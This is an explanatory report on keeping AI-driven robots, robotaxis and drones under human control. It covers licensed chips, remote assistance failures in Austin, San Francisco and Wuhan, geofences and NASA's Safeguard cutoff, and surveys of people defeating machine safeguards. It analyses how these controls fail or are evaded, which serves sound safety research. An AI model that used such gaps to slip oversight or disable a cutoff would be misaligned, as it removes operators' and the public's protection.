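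They find "few—if any" ways to restrict combinations of abilities in every setting without an economic cost, because the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it valuable. A ban needs broad agreement that it is necessary, but many people will think the benefits are worth the risk. Enforcement is also hard because criminals can build robots that break the rules, honest companies can follow the wording of a ban while avoiding its purpose, and inspectors might not be able to keep up with the number of machines.

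Vermeer and colleagues therefore prefer rules that depend on the setting. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, needs almost no regulation in a home but should not be allowed in the Oval Office. They would ban machines outright only in extreme cases, such as armed general-purpose robots with AGI in civilian hands. They want governments to set up the institutions now, while designs are still easy to change. Acting early seems sensible for wired updates and secure radio channels, which cost little if makers include them from the start. A ban on AGI in controllers would be much harder to apply, because an inspector would need a test for when a model is too general.

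### Chips that need a licence

Once a capable model runs on the robot itself, operators can no longer cut it off from a server. A licensed chip might restore some of that control. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, proposed chips that would run AI only with a valid licence, which an authority could refuse to renew, according to Axios. Versions of this technology already exist, but they would need hardening against determined attempts to get around them. The countries with access to advanced chips would also have to agree to build the mechanism into every such chip.

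The proposal concerns the computing behind powerful AI in general, but a robot maker could use the same idea. The amount of control would depend on how long each licence lasted. A stolen robot with a one-day licence could keep working for up to 24 hours, while a robot with a one-minute licence would need an almost constant connection and would stop during a brief network failure. A robot could renew a daily licence through the wire whenever it charged, which would fit RAND's rule on updates and avoid using the radio.

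An expired licence stops only the chip. If a humanoid robot's balance program runs on that chip, the robot falls. To prevent this, the balance program needs a separate processor, or the robot has to kneel before the licence expires. The licensing authority would be another shared point of failure, since a fault there could stop every robot whose licence was due for renewal.

The hardest problem may be that a licensing scheme for the most advanced chips would not cover the laptop that runs Edge0's model or the 8-gigabyte computer that runs Multiverse's. To control robots with small models, governments would have to license ordinary computer chips, which would cost far more and be much harder to enforce. Even then, chips that people already own would keep working without a licence.

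## What happens when the link or the remote staff fail?

Driverless cars carry the AI that steers them, so they don't need a server to stay in their lane. But when the software can't work out what to do, the operator's staff help over a radio link from a distant office. This help can fail if the link drops or if more cars need help than the staff can handle.

### Driving and advising

In teleoperation, a distant person drives the machine, whereas in remote assistance the person only gives advice or approval and the machine still controls its own motion.

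At Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, remote assistance staff answer questions that a car sends, but the car's software can reject their answers, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Tesla told the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey that its staff can go further and take over a car, driving it themselves at up to 10 miles per hour, according to the office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

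Remote assistance is a weak control over the AI. Waymo's staff don't watch the cars continuously, so if the software makes a mistake without detecting a problem, it sends no request and nobody corrects the mistake. Waymo can order its cars to pull over and park, but the software still has to drive them to the curb. Teleoperation gives a person more control if the pictures from the car arrive promptly.

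### How far a car travels during the delay

In February 2026 Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. All seven refused to say how often staff step in, so outsiders can't tell how much the cars depend on remote help. The companies did give some figures for the delay between car and office, and the last column of the table shows how far a car travels in that time at 50 kilometers per hour.

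| Company | One-way delay | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms (500 at worst) | 1.4–1.9 m (6.9 at worst) |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms | 2.1 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 2.8 m |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms | 3.5 m |
| Motional, car to staff | 300 ms | 4.2 m |
| Motional, staff to car | 80 ms | 1.1 m |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | 4.6 m at worst |
| Aurora and Tesla | No figure given | |

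A car at 50 kilometers per hour covers 13.9 meters per second, so in 250 milliseconds it travels

d = 13.9 × 0.25 = 3.5 m.

That counts only the delay before the picture reaches the office. If a person takes one second to react and the command takes 250 milliseconds to return, the car has gone almost 21 meters since the camera took the picture. At Tesla's limit of 10 miles per hour, it would have gone 6.7 meters, which is still more than the length of a car. Low speed therefore makes remote driving much safer, but doesn't remove the risk from delay.

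No federal standard limits the delay. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but says nobody has found the equivalent figure for remote assistance. It worries that advice could arrive too late in an emergency, when tenths of a second matter. That is a good reason not to use remote advice in such emergencies. Emergency braking, like a humanoid's balance, has to run on the machine itself.

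Another quarter of a second makes little difference to a car that has already stopped to wait for advice, unless the scene changes. The wait for a free member of staff can be hundreds of times longer.

### A wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of January 12, 2026, a Waymo with nobody inside passed a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigators, describes the incident.

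The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, and it sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the agent's mistake was hardly worse than what several drivers there did.

Markey's office asks whether the agent lacked a US driver's license or saw outdated images because of a slow connection. Half of Waymo's remote staff work abroad and need only a local license, but this agent was in Michigan, so overseas staffing doesn't explain the error. The investigators have not yet determined the cause.

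All seven companies had told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. This can work when the car has good evidence of its own, for example when its sensors detect a pedestrian ahead and an agent tells it to go. In Austin, the software sent the question because it couldn't classify the bus's signals with confidence, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

A human check improves safety only if the person is right more often than the software would have been in the cases sent for review. If the software's best guess in those cases is right 90% of the time, an agent who is right 99% of the time prevents most of its mistakes. If the software is right 99.9% of the time, the same agent adds mistakes. Waymo could have made the car wait until the stop arms folded, whatever the agent answered, but then an agent could not release a car that had stopped for a parked bus with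 a faulty arm.

In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall to fix how its cars behave around school buses. On November 6, 2026, the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the software update.

### San Francisco, December 20, 2025

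A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The blackout also caused a surge of confirmation requests, and the staff fell behind, so cars waited for answers in already congested streets.

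Outside experts first suspected the blackout had cut the cellular connection, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). In its later account, Waymo blamed the backlog and didn't mention a lost connection. Philip Koopman, a driverless-car expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune it looked like an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the trouble began.

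*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) collects the available records. Waymo had 829 cars in the blackout area, which stopped for more than two minutes a total of 1,593 times. Some news reports misreported this as 1,500 stalled cars. In 96% of these cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest, up to 64 cars.

One of the cars blocked the road at the substation fire, and firefighters had to move it so that more crews could get through. Another stopped an ambulance and delayed it by 40 minutes. A third blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building. A stalled Waymo delayed a city transit vehicle by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

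SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It says that its staff were too busy to record everything and that it is hard to separate the effect of the cars from that of the blackout.

Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but the city received most of the reports between 6 and 8 p.m. The suspension prevented new rides but couldn't move cars that had already stalled. An operator who wants to clear the streets in an emergency has to give the order while the cars can still drive.

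### How 70 people fall behind

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or 43 cars per person. A simple queue shows how a blackout in one city could overwhelm them. It rests on these assumptions:

- All 70 people answer requests, and each request takes one minute.
- 800 cars are in the blackout and 2,200 are elsewhere.
- Each car elsewhere sends one request an hour and gets an answer at once.
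- A car that is waiting stands still and sends no further requests.

The time per request and the hourly rate are guesses, because Waymo publishes neither. The staffing figure also dates from two months after the blackout.

On an ordinary day the whole fleet would send 50 requests a minute, which 70 people can easily handle. During the blackout, cars elsewhere still take up about 37 of the 70 staff. That leaves r = 33.3 answers a minute for the N = 800 cars in the dark. If each of these drives for a minutes between requests, then once the staff are overloaded, the wait in minutes for each answer is

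W = N / r − a = 24 − a.

| Driving time between requests | Wait for each answer | Cars standing still at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1 minute (hardly any queue) | 26 |
| 20 minutes | 4 minutes | 133 |
| 10 minutes | 14 minutes | 467 |

The staff can keep up until each car sends requests more often than about once every 23 minutes. Beyond that rate, the wait grows quickly. With 110 people on duty instead of 70, there would be almost no queue even in the last row of the table, but more than half of them would be idle on an ordinary day.

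The model doesn't match the blackout exactly. In the last two rows, the staff release 33 cars a minute, so 1,593 long stops would accumulate in 48 minutes, but the trouble in San Francisco lasted for hours. The overload may have come in bursts, or Waymo may have had fewer people available or needed longer for each request.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggests other complications in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. Companies in this industry often have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests, which can make delays worse than a staff shortage alone would. The cars may also have rejected the staff's advice. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so answering one car's request didn't help until the car in front moved.

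An office can operate with one person for every 43 cars because most cars need help at different times. In a blackout, hundreds of cars have the same problem at once. A company that bases its staffing on ordinary days will overlook this kind of common-cause failure.

### Wuhan, March 31, 2026

Police in Wuhan, China, began receiving reports of stalled robotaxis at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars belonged to Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu. A traffic officer quoted in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) said at least 100 had stopped.

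Some passengers spent nearly two hours in their cars. The doors opened, but many cars had stopped in the middle of busy roads, and their passengers were afraid to get out. One of these passengers, Lu Guanggu, was stranded on an elevated section of a ring road. Wang (2026) reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that a recorded voice blamed a "network issue" about half an hour after the car stopped. Videos appeared to show other vehicles rear-ending stalled cars, though police said nobody was injured.

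One passenger who pressed the emergency button reached a person within seconds, was told that the network had failed, and left the car. Another pressed it several times and was cut off each time, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). That passenger then called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered.

The cause is probably a failure in Baidu's cloud system or in the connection to it, but neither Baidu nor the police have confirmed this. Police reported only a "system failure". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a break in communication between the cars and Baidu's central system was more likely than a fault in the driving software. In July, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) stated as fact, without naming a source, that the cars had lost contact with the cloud and stopped where they were to minimize risk. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启*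 (2026) reports that by September Baidu still had not published the cause or what it had changed.

Lu said his car left the main carriageway once the emergency system responded. At least one of the cars could therefore still drive, which fits a lost connection better than a breakdown on board.

China responded by suspending new permits for driverless vehicles, so companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, begin new trials or expand to another city, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Three government agencies also told cities to review the safety of their fleets. The review ended in late June, and some cities then resumed issuing permits, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Baidu's service returned to three Wuhan districts in August.

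The pause put pressure on the whole industry to prevent another mass stoppage. But because the cause remains secret, other companies can't check whether their cars have the same weakness. Gioino (2026) points out in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* that the United States had no comparable pause after San Francisco and still has no federal safety law for driverless vehicles.

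### Where to stop

A driverless car that can't continue is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition, a stopped or parked state that poses as little danger as possible. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars do this when they can't reach the remote staff in time, typically by pulling over. In Wuhan and San Francisco, many cars stopped in traffic instead.

Smith has argued for years that the industry's standard definition of a "minimal risk condition" needs a minimum requirement, because a car stopped in a busy lane can meet it. He thinks a car that pauses in a live lane to wait for help, as no human driver would, arguably shouldn't qualify as level 4, the grade for cars that can handle such situations without a person.

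A stop that is safe for one car can also be dangerous when many cars stop at once. Traffic can usually get around one stalled robotaxi, but a hundred stopped together can block the routes that ambulances and tow trucks need. The definition concerns a single vehicle, so every car in a fleet could meet it and the fleet could still stop traffic across a city.

Pulling over is better than stopping in a lane, but it requires more working equipment, just as a humanoid needs a working controller to kneel. The car has to find a gap, change lanes and avoid cyclists. It can still do this if only the radio has failed, but if the cameras or the driving software have failed, braking in the lane may be the best option left.

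A draft of a mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June 2026, would require a car's onboard system to handle a bad connection or a failure of remote assistance. According to 数智研究社, the maker may not leave the problem to the remote staff. The rule would cover both what probably went wrong in Wuhan and cases where the link works but nobody answers, as in San Francisco.

Drone rules have long had to address lost links, because a drone can't safely switch off in midair. The EU's rules for its C2 and C3 classes require an untethered drone to have a reliable and predictable way to regain a lost command link or end the flight with less danger to others. Drones that lose their link commonly hover, land where they are or fly back to the takeoff point.

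When a drone loses its link, hovering drains the battery, landing at once may put it on a road, and flying home requires a working position reading and a clear path. But unlike the robotaxi passengers in Wuhan, the drone's operator knows in advance what it should do, and can choose a flight area where that is safe.

### Loosening the check

Operators have a reason to weaken a control that often stops their machines. Three days after the blackout, Waymo said it had introduced its confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" when it had fewer cars, and was now refining them to suit its larger fleet. New software would tell the cars about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark signals "more decisively".

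This change is much more careful than taping down a gate switch. Waymo announced it publicly, and the old check had just helped to block an ambulance. If the staff nearly always answered yes, the requests slowed the crossings and made them hardly any safer.

The blackout is limited evidence for the change. Waymo told city officials that its cars had crossed the 7,000 dark signals without incident, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Even if those crossings were independent, a perfect record would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate as high as about one incident in 2,300 crossings. Some of the cars crossed only after a person had approved, so the record doesn't show how safely they cross without a person's approval.

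Waymo has not published how often its cars now send requests, or how they have performed at dark signals since the update. In November 2026 it recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars over two faults (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Some cars had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped when police signaled by hand. Nothing connects either fault to the change after the blackout. But the second fault is worrying for the next power cut, because police directed traffic by hand at some of San Francisco's dark intersections during the blackout.

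The update also covers only one kind of emergency. On November 18, 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

More staff would shorten the queue without weakening the check. According to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026), Waymo told the city in March that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but its representatives declined to say when it would have enough capacity for faster responses. To keep February's ratio with 4,488 cars, Waymo would need about 105 people on duty. Since July 2026, a California law that also provides for emergency boundary orders has required operators to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds. That rule would have spared the dispatcher a 53-minute call, but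 someone would still have had to move the stalled cars.

Waymo could also keep more of its checks if its cars pulled over before sending their requests. A car at the curb could wait 14 minutes without blocking an ambulance. Cars couldn't pull over in the middle of an intersection or on a street with no free curb, so the software would have to recognize a dark traffic signal early enough to stop before reaching it.

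## Can a geofence keep a machine inside a boundary?

The California law that gives first responders a 30-second hotline also lets them order driverless cars out of an area. A geofence like this has four parts. A map stores the boundary, usually as coordinates. A position estimate, often from satellite signals, gives the machine's location. A rule sets how the machine must respond near the line, for example by stopping and hovering if it is a drone. Finally, something must enforce the rule, such as the drone's flight software or a device that cuts its motors.

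Unlike a steel fence, a geofence depends on all of these and fails if any one of them does. A drone with perfect software will still fly into an airport's airspace if its map puts the airport in the wrong place. *Safeguard*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center by Young, Dill and colleagues, cites a study that classed a drone's failure to stay in its permitted area as a potentially catastrophic hazard. At the time, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, was receiving more than 100 reports a month of improper drone flights.

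### A fence inside the autopilot

Most drone geofences are part of the autopilot, the computer that flies the drone. Young and colleagues note that the geofence and autopilot typically share a processor and an operating system. Stevens and Atkins describe the same weakness in *Multi-Mode Guidance for an Independent Multicopter Geofencing System*, noting that one set of hardware and software handles every part of the flight, including the boundary.

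Such a geofence works well when a pilot steers toward an airport by mistake, because the autopilot is working and can reject the command. It is much weaker when the autopilot itself is at fault. If the software freezes, the geofence probably freezes too, and if the autopilot has the wrong position, the geofence checks that position against the map. The Therac-25 radiation machine had the same flaw.

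Designers can enforce a boundary in four main ways, which differ mostly in how much they rely on the machine's own controller.

| Design | What acts at the boundary | If the machine's controller fails |
|---|---|---|
| A warning that the user can dismiss | The user | The user may be unable to turn the machine back |
| A lock in the machine's own software | The controller | The lock probably fails too |
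| A safety-rated space limit on a robot arm | A safety controller that stops the drives | The arm still stops |
| A separate device with its own positioning | The device, which cuts the motors | The motors still stop, and a drone falls |

### DJI replaces its locks with warnings

DJI, the Chinese company that makes the most drones, introduced geofencing in 2013. In January 2015, after one of its drones crashed at the White House, it announced an update that would block flights over Washington and around more than 10,000 airports. Fortune (2015) reported that most owners did not have to install it. Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories* reported that a geofenced drone would not take off inside a restricted zone, and would slow down and hover if it approached one from outside.

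On January 13, 2025, DJI began replacing the locks in the United States with warnings (DJI, 2025). Pilots now get an alert in the flight app, which they can ignore. DJI had started the same change in Europe a year earlier. In November 2025, it extended the change to all its remaining markets (DJI, 2025).

DJI gave several reasons. Regulators hold the operator responsible for where a drone flies, and in more than a decade none had made geofencing compulsory. DJI's map of the airspace around airports also didn't always match the FAA's. In a second post, DJI explained that the locks caused delays, because a pilot with instant approval through the FAA's system still had to apply to DJI and wait for a person to review the request. DroneXL (2025) reports that Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, said about half of US urban areas lie in controlled airspace. A colleague described the search for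 a missing child in bad weather, when rescuers had no time to request permission. DJI knew of no documented case in which such a delay had led to a death.

Welsh also said that the lock "was never going to stop a bad actor". That is true, but it is a poor reason to remove a safeguard meant for people who don't know the rules. Brendan Schulman, who used to run policy at DJI, warned that the change could have an "enormous impact", especially among pilots who know little about airspace. He said there was substantial evidence that automatic geofencing had made aviation safer. DJI answers that Europe has seen "no evidence of increased risk", but its post includes no figures. The change has probably led to more accidental flights into restricted areas, though nobody has shown how many.

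The delays are DJI's best argument, since a lock that holds up a rescue does harm. But faster unlocking, or a standing exemption for rescue services, could have solved much of that problem while keeping the lock for everyone else.

Four days before the US change, a small DJI drone hit a firefighting plane over the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. The locks were still in force then, although critics of the new policy cited the crash. The FAA had temporarily closed the airspace, but a lock can enforce a temporary closure only if the drone has received it. *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*, published by Hunterbrook, an outlet tied to an investment firm, quotes an explanation that these locks depend heavily on a live connection. An out-of-date map may therefore explain why the lock didn't prevent the collision.

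Scientific American reports that the US communications regulator barred imports of new DJI models in December 2025. The ban does not restore the geofencing locks on drones Americans already own.

### Space limits on a robot arm

An industrial arm is much easier to confine because its joint sensors provide enough data to calculate where every part of it is, without satellites. Its map changes only when somebody rebuilds the work cell.

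A safety controller compares the arm's calculated position with the boundary and stops the drives if the arm reaches it. ISO 10218-1, the industrial robot standard, treats this limit as a safety function. If an AI model commands the arm to cross the boundary, the controller will stop the arm, provided the model can't change the limit's settings.

The limit has to be set inside the real boundary because the arm takes time to stop. If its tip is moving at 2 meters per second and brakes evenly to a stop in half a second, it travels another half meter.

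### A separate cutoff for drones

NASA's Safeguard is a small unit mounted on a drone that works independently of the autopilot. It has its own positioning system and its own copy of the boundary, which the operator loads before the flight.

Safeguard continuously estimates how far the drone could travel if its motors lost power at that moment. Young and colleagues call this distance ε and use it to draw three lines:

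- The hard boundary is the line that the drone must never cross.
- The terminate boundary lies ε inside it. If the drone gets that far, Safeguard treats it as out of control and ends the flight.
- The warning boundary lies farther in, at ρ × ε, where ρ is a number above 1 that the operator chooses. Here the autopilot or the pilot still has a chance to turn back.

All three lines matter because cutting the power is the last resort. As NASA describes it, the drone first looks for another route, then tries to make an emergency landing, and loses power only if both fail.

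The unit is easier to check than an autopilot because it does very little. Its main task is to decide whether a point lies inside a shape, and it uses two methods. One draws a line outward from the drone and counts how many times the line crosses the boundary. An odd number means the drone is inside. The other counts how many times the boundary winds around the drone. The NASA team verified both algorithms mathematically and, in the process, found awkward shapes that could have caused errors.

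*Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report* (Geuther, Glaab and colleagues, 2020) describes how the Safeguard unit ends a drone's flight. A relay in the unit stays closed unless the drone comes too close to the boundary or flies too high, either of two satellite position sources fails, or the two sources disagree by too much. When the relay opens, a companion box fires a small explosive cutter that severs the motors' power cable.

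Losing the position signal therefore ends the flight, much as a broken wire stops a machine with a hardwired emergency stop. The last step is less protected against failure than in Siemens' reference circuit, because there is only one cutter and it needs current to fire. A dead battery in the companion box would presumably leave the motors running. The NASA team considered heavy-duty relays for the drone but found them too large, heavy and hot.

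The team made 48 flights with Safeguard. In eight of them, the unit triggered a simulated termination that lit a lamp or cut a dummy wire. In two others, it cut the motors.

In the first of these drops, the drone was supposed to search a field and then head for the southwestern boundary. When the operator switched it to automatic flight, it surged upward, went into an emergency landing mode and drifted west with the wind. The safety pilot was still trying to regain control when Safeguard cut the power, and the drone came down inside the boundary. This is better evidence than a rehearsed test, because the autopilot had really failed and the drone was heading for a different side of the field. The second drone flew its planned route and also came down inside the boundary. Ten correct triggers are still far too few to establish a failure rate for the device like those given for factory circuits.

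Rockets have carried independent cutoffs for decades. A flight termination system ends a rocket's thrust or breaks the rocket apart with explosives before it can reach a populated area. Traditionally, a safety officer on the ground tracked the rocket and sent the command by radio. Many newer rockets carry a unit that triggers the system automatically, using its own navigation and stored limits. This unit is separate from the computer that steers the rocket. But an independent cutoff can still be too slow. On the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship, in April 2023, the system fired its explosives, but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up.

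### How far inside the line the power must go off

A drone that loses power keeps moving forward as it falls. Let h be its height, v its forward speed and g the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 meters per second squared. Without air resistance, the fall takes

t = √(2h / g),

and the drone lands a distance d = v × t ahead. At a height of 100 meters and a speed of 15 meters per second, that gives

t = √(200 / 9.81) = 4.5 s

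d = 15 × 4.5 = 68 m.

The cutoff therefore has to act at least 68 meters inside the boundary. If the device needs another 0.55 seconds to react, the time step Safeguard uses in its own calculation, the distance grows to 76 meters. Any error in the measured position comes on top. (A car at the same speed could brake hard and stop in about 16 meters, if its brakes work.)

Flying more slowly helps more than flying lower. Halving the speed halves the distance, while halving the height shortens it by only about 30%. On a field 130 meters across, a drone at 100 meters and 15 meters per second could not fly toward the nearest side from any point, because even the center is only 65 meters away from it.

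NASA's two drops show how far the simple formula can be from the truth.

| Drone | Height and speed at cutoff | Wind | Distance by the formula | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarot X6 | 39 m, 4.2 m/s | 8 knots | 11 m | About 17 m |
| DJI S1000 | 28.5 m, 4.9 m/s | 6 knots | 12 m | About 15 m |

(The figure for the Tarot is an estimate, because its recorders lost the end of the fall. It was also already descending, which the formula's result in the table takes into account.)

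Both drones went farther than the formula predicts, although air resistance might be expected to shorten the fall path. The wind was behind them, and their propellers probably still gave some lift as they spun down. Geuther and colleagues worked out an allowance of 0.57 meters per knot of wind for a fall from 30 meters. For a drone at that height moving at 5 meters per second in a 15-knot wind, the formula's 12.4 meters plus 8.6 meters for wind comes to 21 meters. They then rounded the wind allowance up to 10 meters, which raised the total to 22.4. The stadium where they first planned to hold a drone contest had about 27 meters between the flight area and the nearest boundary, which left less than 5 meters for errors in position. They later moved the contest to a speedway, where the distance was 40 meters.

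The effect of wind is harder to predict for a fall from 100 meters. The formula gives an impact speed of 44 meters per second, but NASA's drones stopped accelerating at about 16 or 17. At that speed the fall would take at least six seconds, so the wind would have longer to push the drone, but drag would slow its forward motion. The 68 meters may be more than enough on a calm day but too little with a strong wind behind the drone. Scaling up NASA's wind allowance in proportion to height would add about 28 meters in a 15-knot wind, though 100 meters is far above the heights the team tested.

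The cutoff protects people outside the boundary but endangers anyone underneath the drone. A drone falling at 17 meters per second hits the ground at about 60 kilometers per hour. A parachute would soften the landing but give the wind more time to carry the drone, so the cutoff would have to act even farther inside the boundary. A separate cutoff is therefore best suited to areas that the operator can keep clear of people.

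### False positions and old maps

A geofence compares the machine's estimated position with a boundary on a map. Satellite signals are weak by the time they reach the ground, and buildings can block or reflect them. Someone can also transmit false signals that make a receiver report the wrong position. The machine may then cross the real boundary while its software still places it inside, in which case the geofence won't trigger the motor cutoff, however reliable the cutoff is.

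A second receiver gives little protection against this if it relies on the same satellites, because both can report the same wrong position. Safeguard checks for disagreement between its two position sources, so it would not detect this common-cause failure. The units in the NASA drops got both positions from GPS. An earlier prototype paired GPS with a network of small ground transmitters. Fooling both systems at once would be much harder, but someone has to install the transmitters around every site.

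Ordinary mistakes can also cause position errors. The NASA team first mounted the antennas on a tray under the drone's body, and the errors fell sharply once the team moved the antennas to the top, where they had a clear view of the sky.

A map can be wrong from the start or go out of date. Young and colleagues borrow their rules for boundary data from commercial aviation, which requires data to be accurate, complete, current and traceable to its origin. Their mathematical proofs cover the software that checks the boundary, but software that works perfectly will still enforce a wrong boundary.

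Airports rarely move, so an old map of them is still useful. The area around a wildfire or a burst gas main may be dangerous for only a few hours, and a map from the day before won't include it. Frequent updates solve that problem, but they need a connection, and an intruder who can send updates can also move the boundary. RAND's proposed keep-away transmitters would mark a sensitive site on the spot, making old maps less of a problem. They would still depend on each machine to obey the signal.

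### Ordering driverless cars out of an area

California's emergency rules for driverless cars took effect on July 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States of America*. A local emergency official can now send a company a geofencing directive that bars its cars from entering an area and requires any already inside to leave. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that companies have two minutes to direct their fleets out, and that a violation can lead to their permit being restricted or suspended.

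The May 2024 draft of the underlying law, California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024), gives a company two minutes to send the order but sets no deadline for the last car to leave the area. It also lets officials describe the area by a street address or an intersection, so within the same two minutes the company has to turn that description into a boundary its cars can use.

This is a lock in the machine's own software. The official sends the order to the company, which relays it by radio to the car, and the car has to drive itself out. The order can't move a car that has lost its link or stalled, as happened in the San Francisco blackout. The rule's main strength is the penalty, because a robotaxi company controls every car it runs and can lose its permit. DJI, by contrast, sold its drones to millions of separate owners.

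On July 4, three days after the rules took effect, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state's transportation secretary that the manual overrides for public safety staff had reportedly not worked as designed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). That account doesn't mention a geofencing directive, so it doesn't show how well one works.

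The city then used a planned geofence for Fleet Week in October. KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?* reports that it kept Waymo and Zoox out of the Presidio and large parts of the Marina District and the Embarcadero. Barmann (2026), in *Tuesday Morning Topline*, lists some of the limits, including no pickups or drop-offs north of Lombard Street in the Marina. San Francisco had done the same for other large events, including a music festival. Companies have days to load and test a planned boundary, which makes it much easier to carry out than an emergency order.

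Geofences can also keep passengers from getting where they need to go. Law professor Bryant Walker Smith told ABC7 that keeping driverless cars away from big events might work as a short-term measure, but that in the long run a janitor still has to get home at night and an emergency room technician still has to reach the hospital.

On November 11, 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways after three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Restrictions and corrective action after similar incidents in May had evidently not been enough. The ban covers far more road than the closures did, but it should be easier for the cars to follow because freeways don't move the way construction zones do.

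## How do people and intruders get around these controls?

Factory workers get around a control by bridging a switch or unscrewing it, which lets the machine run with its guard open. They rarely announce this, whereas DJI told its customers when it removed the locks from its drones, and Waymo announced that its cars would request fewer confirmations.

Germany's accident insurers have tried twice to find out how often people defeat machine safeguards. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, gathered estimates from nearly 1,000 people and examined about 200 machines with defeated safeguards. About 65% of the people were inspectors or company safety engineers, and the rest were other staff and managers on training courses, though summaries of the study call them all safety experts.

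The study's best-known figure is 37%, but sources differ on whether it refers to machines or safeguards. According to a DGUV press release, tampering affects at least 37% of stationary industrial machines. DGUV's original German text gives the figure as just under 37% of safeguards. Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, who worked on the study, also count safeguards in *Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines* (2006), with 14% defeated permanently and 23% temporarily.

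The difference matters because one machine can have several safeguards. Suppose every machine has three. If workers defeat 37% of all safeguards, scattered at random, the share of machines with at least one defeated safeguard is

1 − 0.63³ = 75%.

If workers who defeat one safeguard on a machine always defeat the other two as well, the share is only 37%.

The second survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, collected answers about machines from 839 people between 2020 and 2022. On average, they estimated that workers had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines, including 10% where the safeguard stayed off permanently. A permanent defeat is especially dangerous because a colleague may trust a guard that no longer works.

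The figures of 37% and 27.2%, from surveys 15 years apart, aren't directly comparable, because the first is for safeguards in metalworking and the second is for machines across all industries. For woodworking and metalworking companies, the later figure was 39.6%. Most respondents (57.3%) thought that defeating had become rarer over the previous decade, and they may be right, but the two surveys can't confirm it.

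Both surveys relied on respondents' estimates rather than inspections of a representative sample of machines. Respondents to the later survey volunteered after seeing it at trade fairs, in seminars and journals, or on social media. People who had often seen safeguards defeated may have been more likely to respond, which would raise the figure. But almost 70% of the respondents were safety professionals, and workers have good reason to hide bridged switches from them, which could lower it. Individual estimates also varied widely, so the evidence supports only a rough figure of perhaps a quarter of machines.

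Estimates of the harm are weaker still. A quarter of the respondents in the later survey knew of an accident caused by a defeated safeguard at a company where they worked or advised. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) estimates about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany and cites the same survey. The 2006 study looked for a firmer number in the insurers' accident statistics, but these did not record defeated safeguards as a cause.

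### What managers know

According to DGUV, 50.7% of respondents said a superior had known about a defeated safeguard, while only 16.9% could say this had never happened.

| | Managers tolerate defeating | Managers do not |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with a defeated safeguard | 33% | 22.9% |
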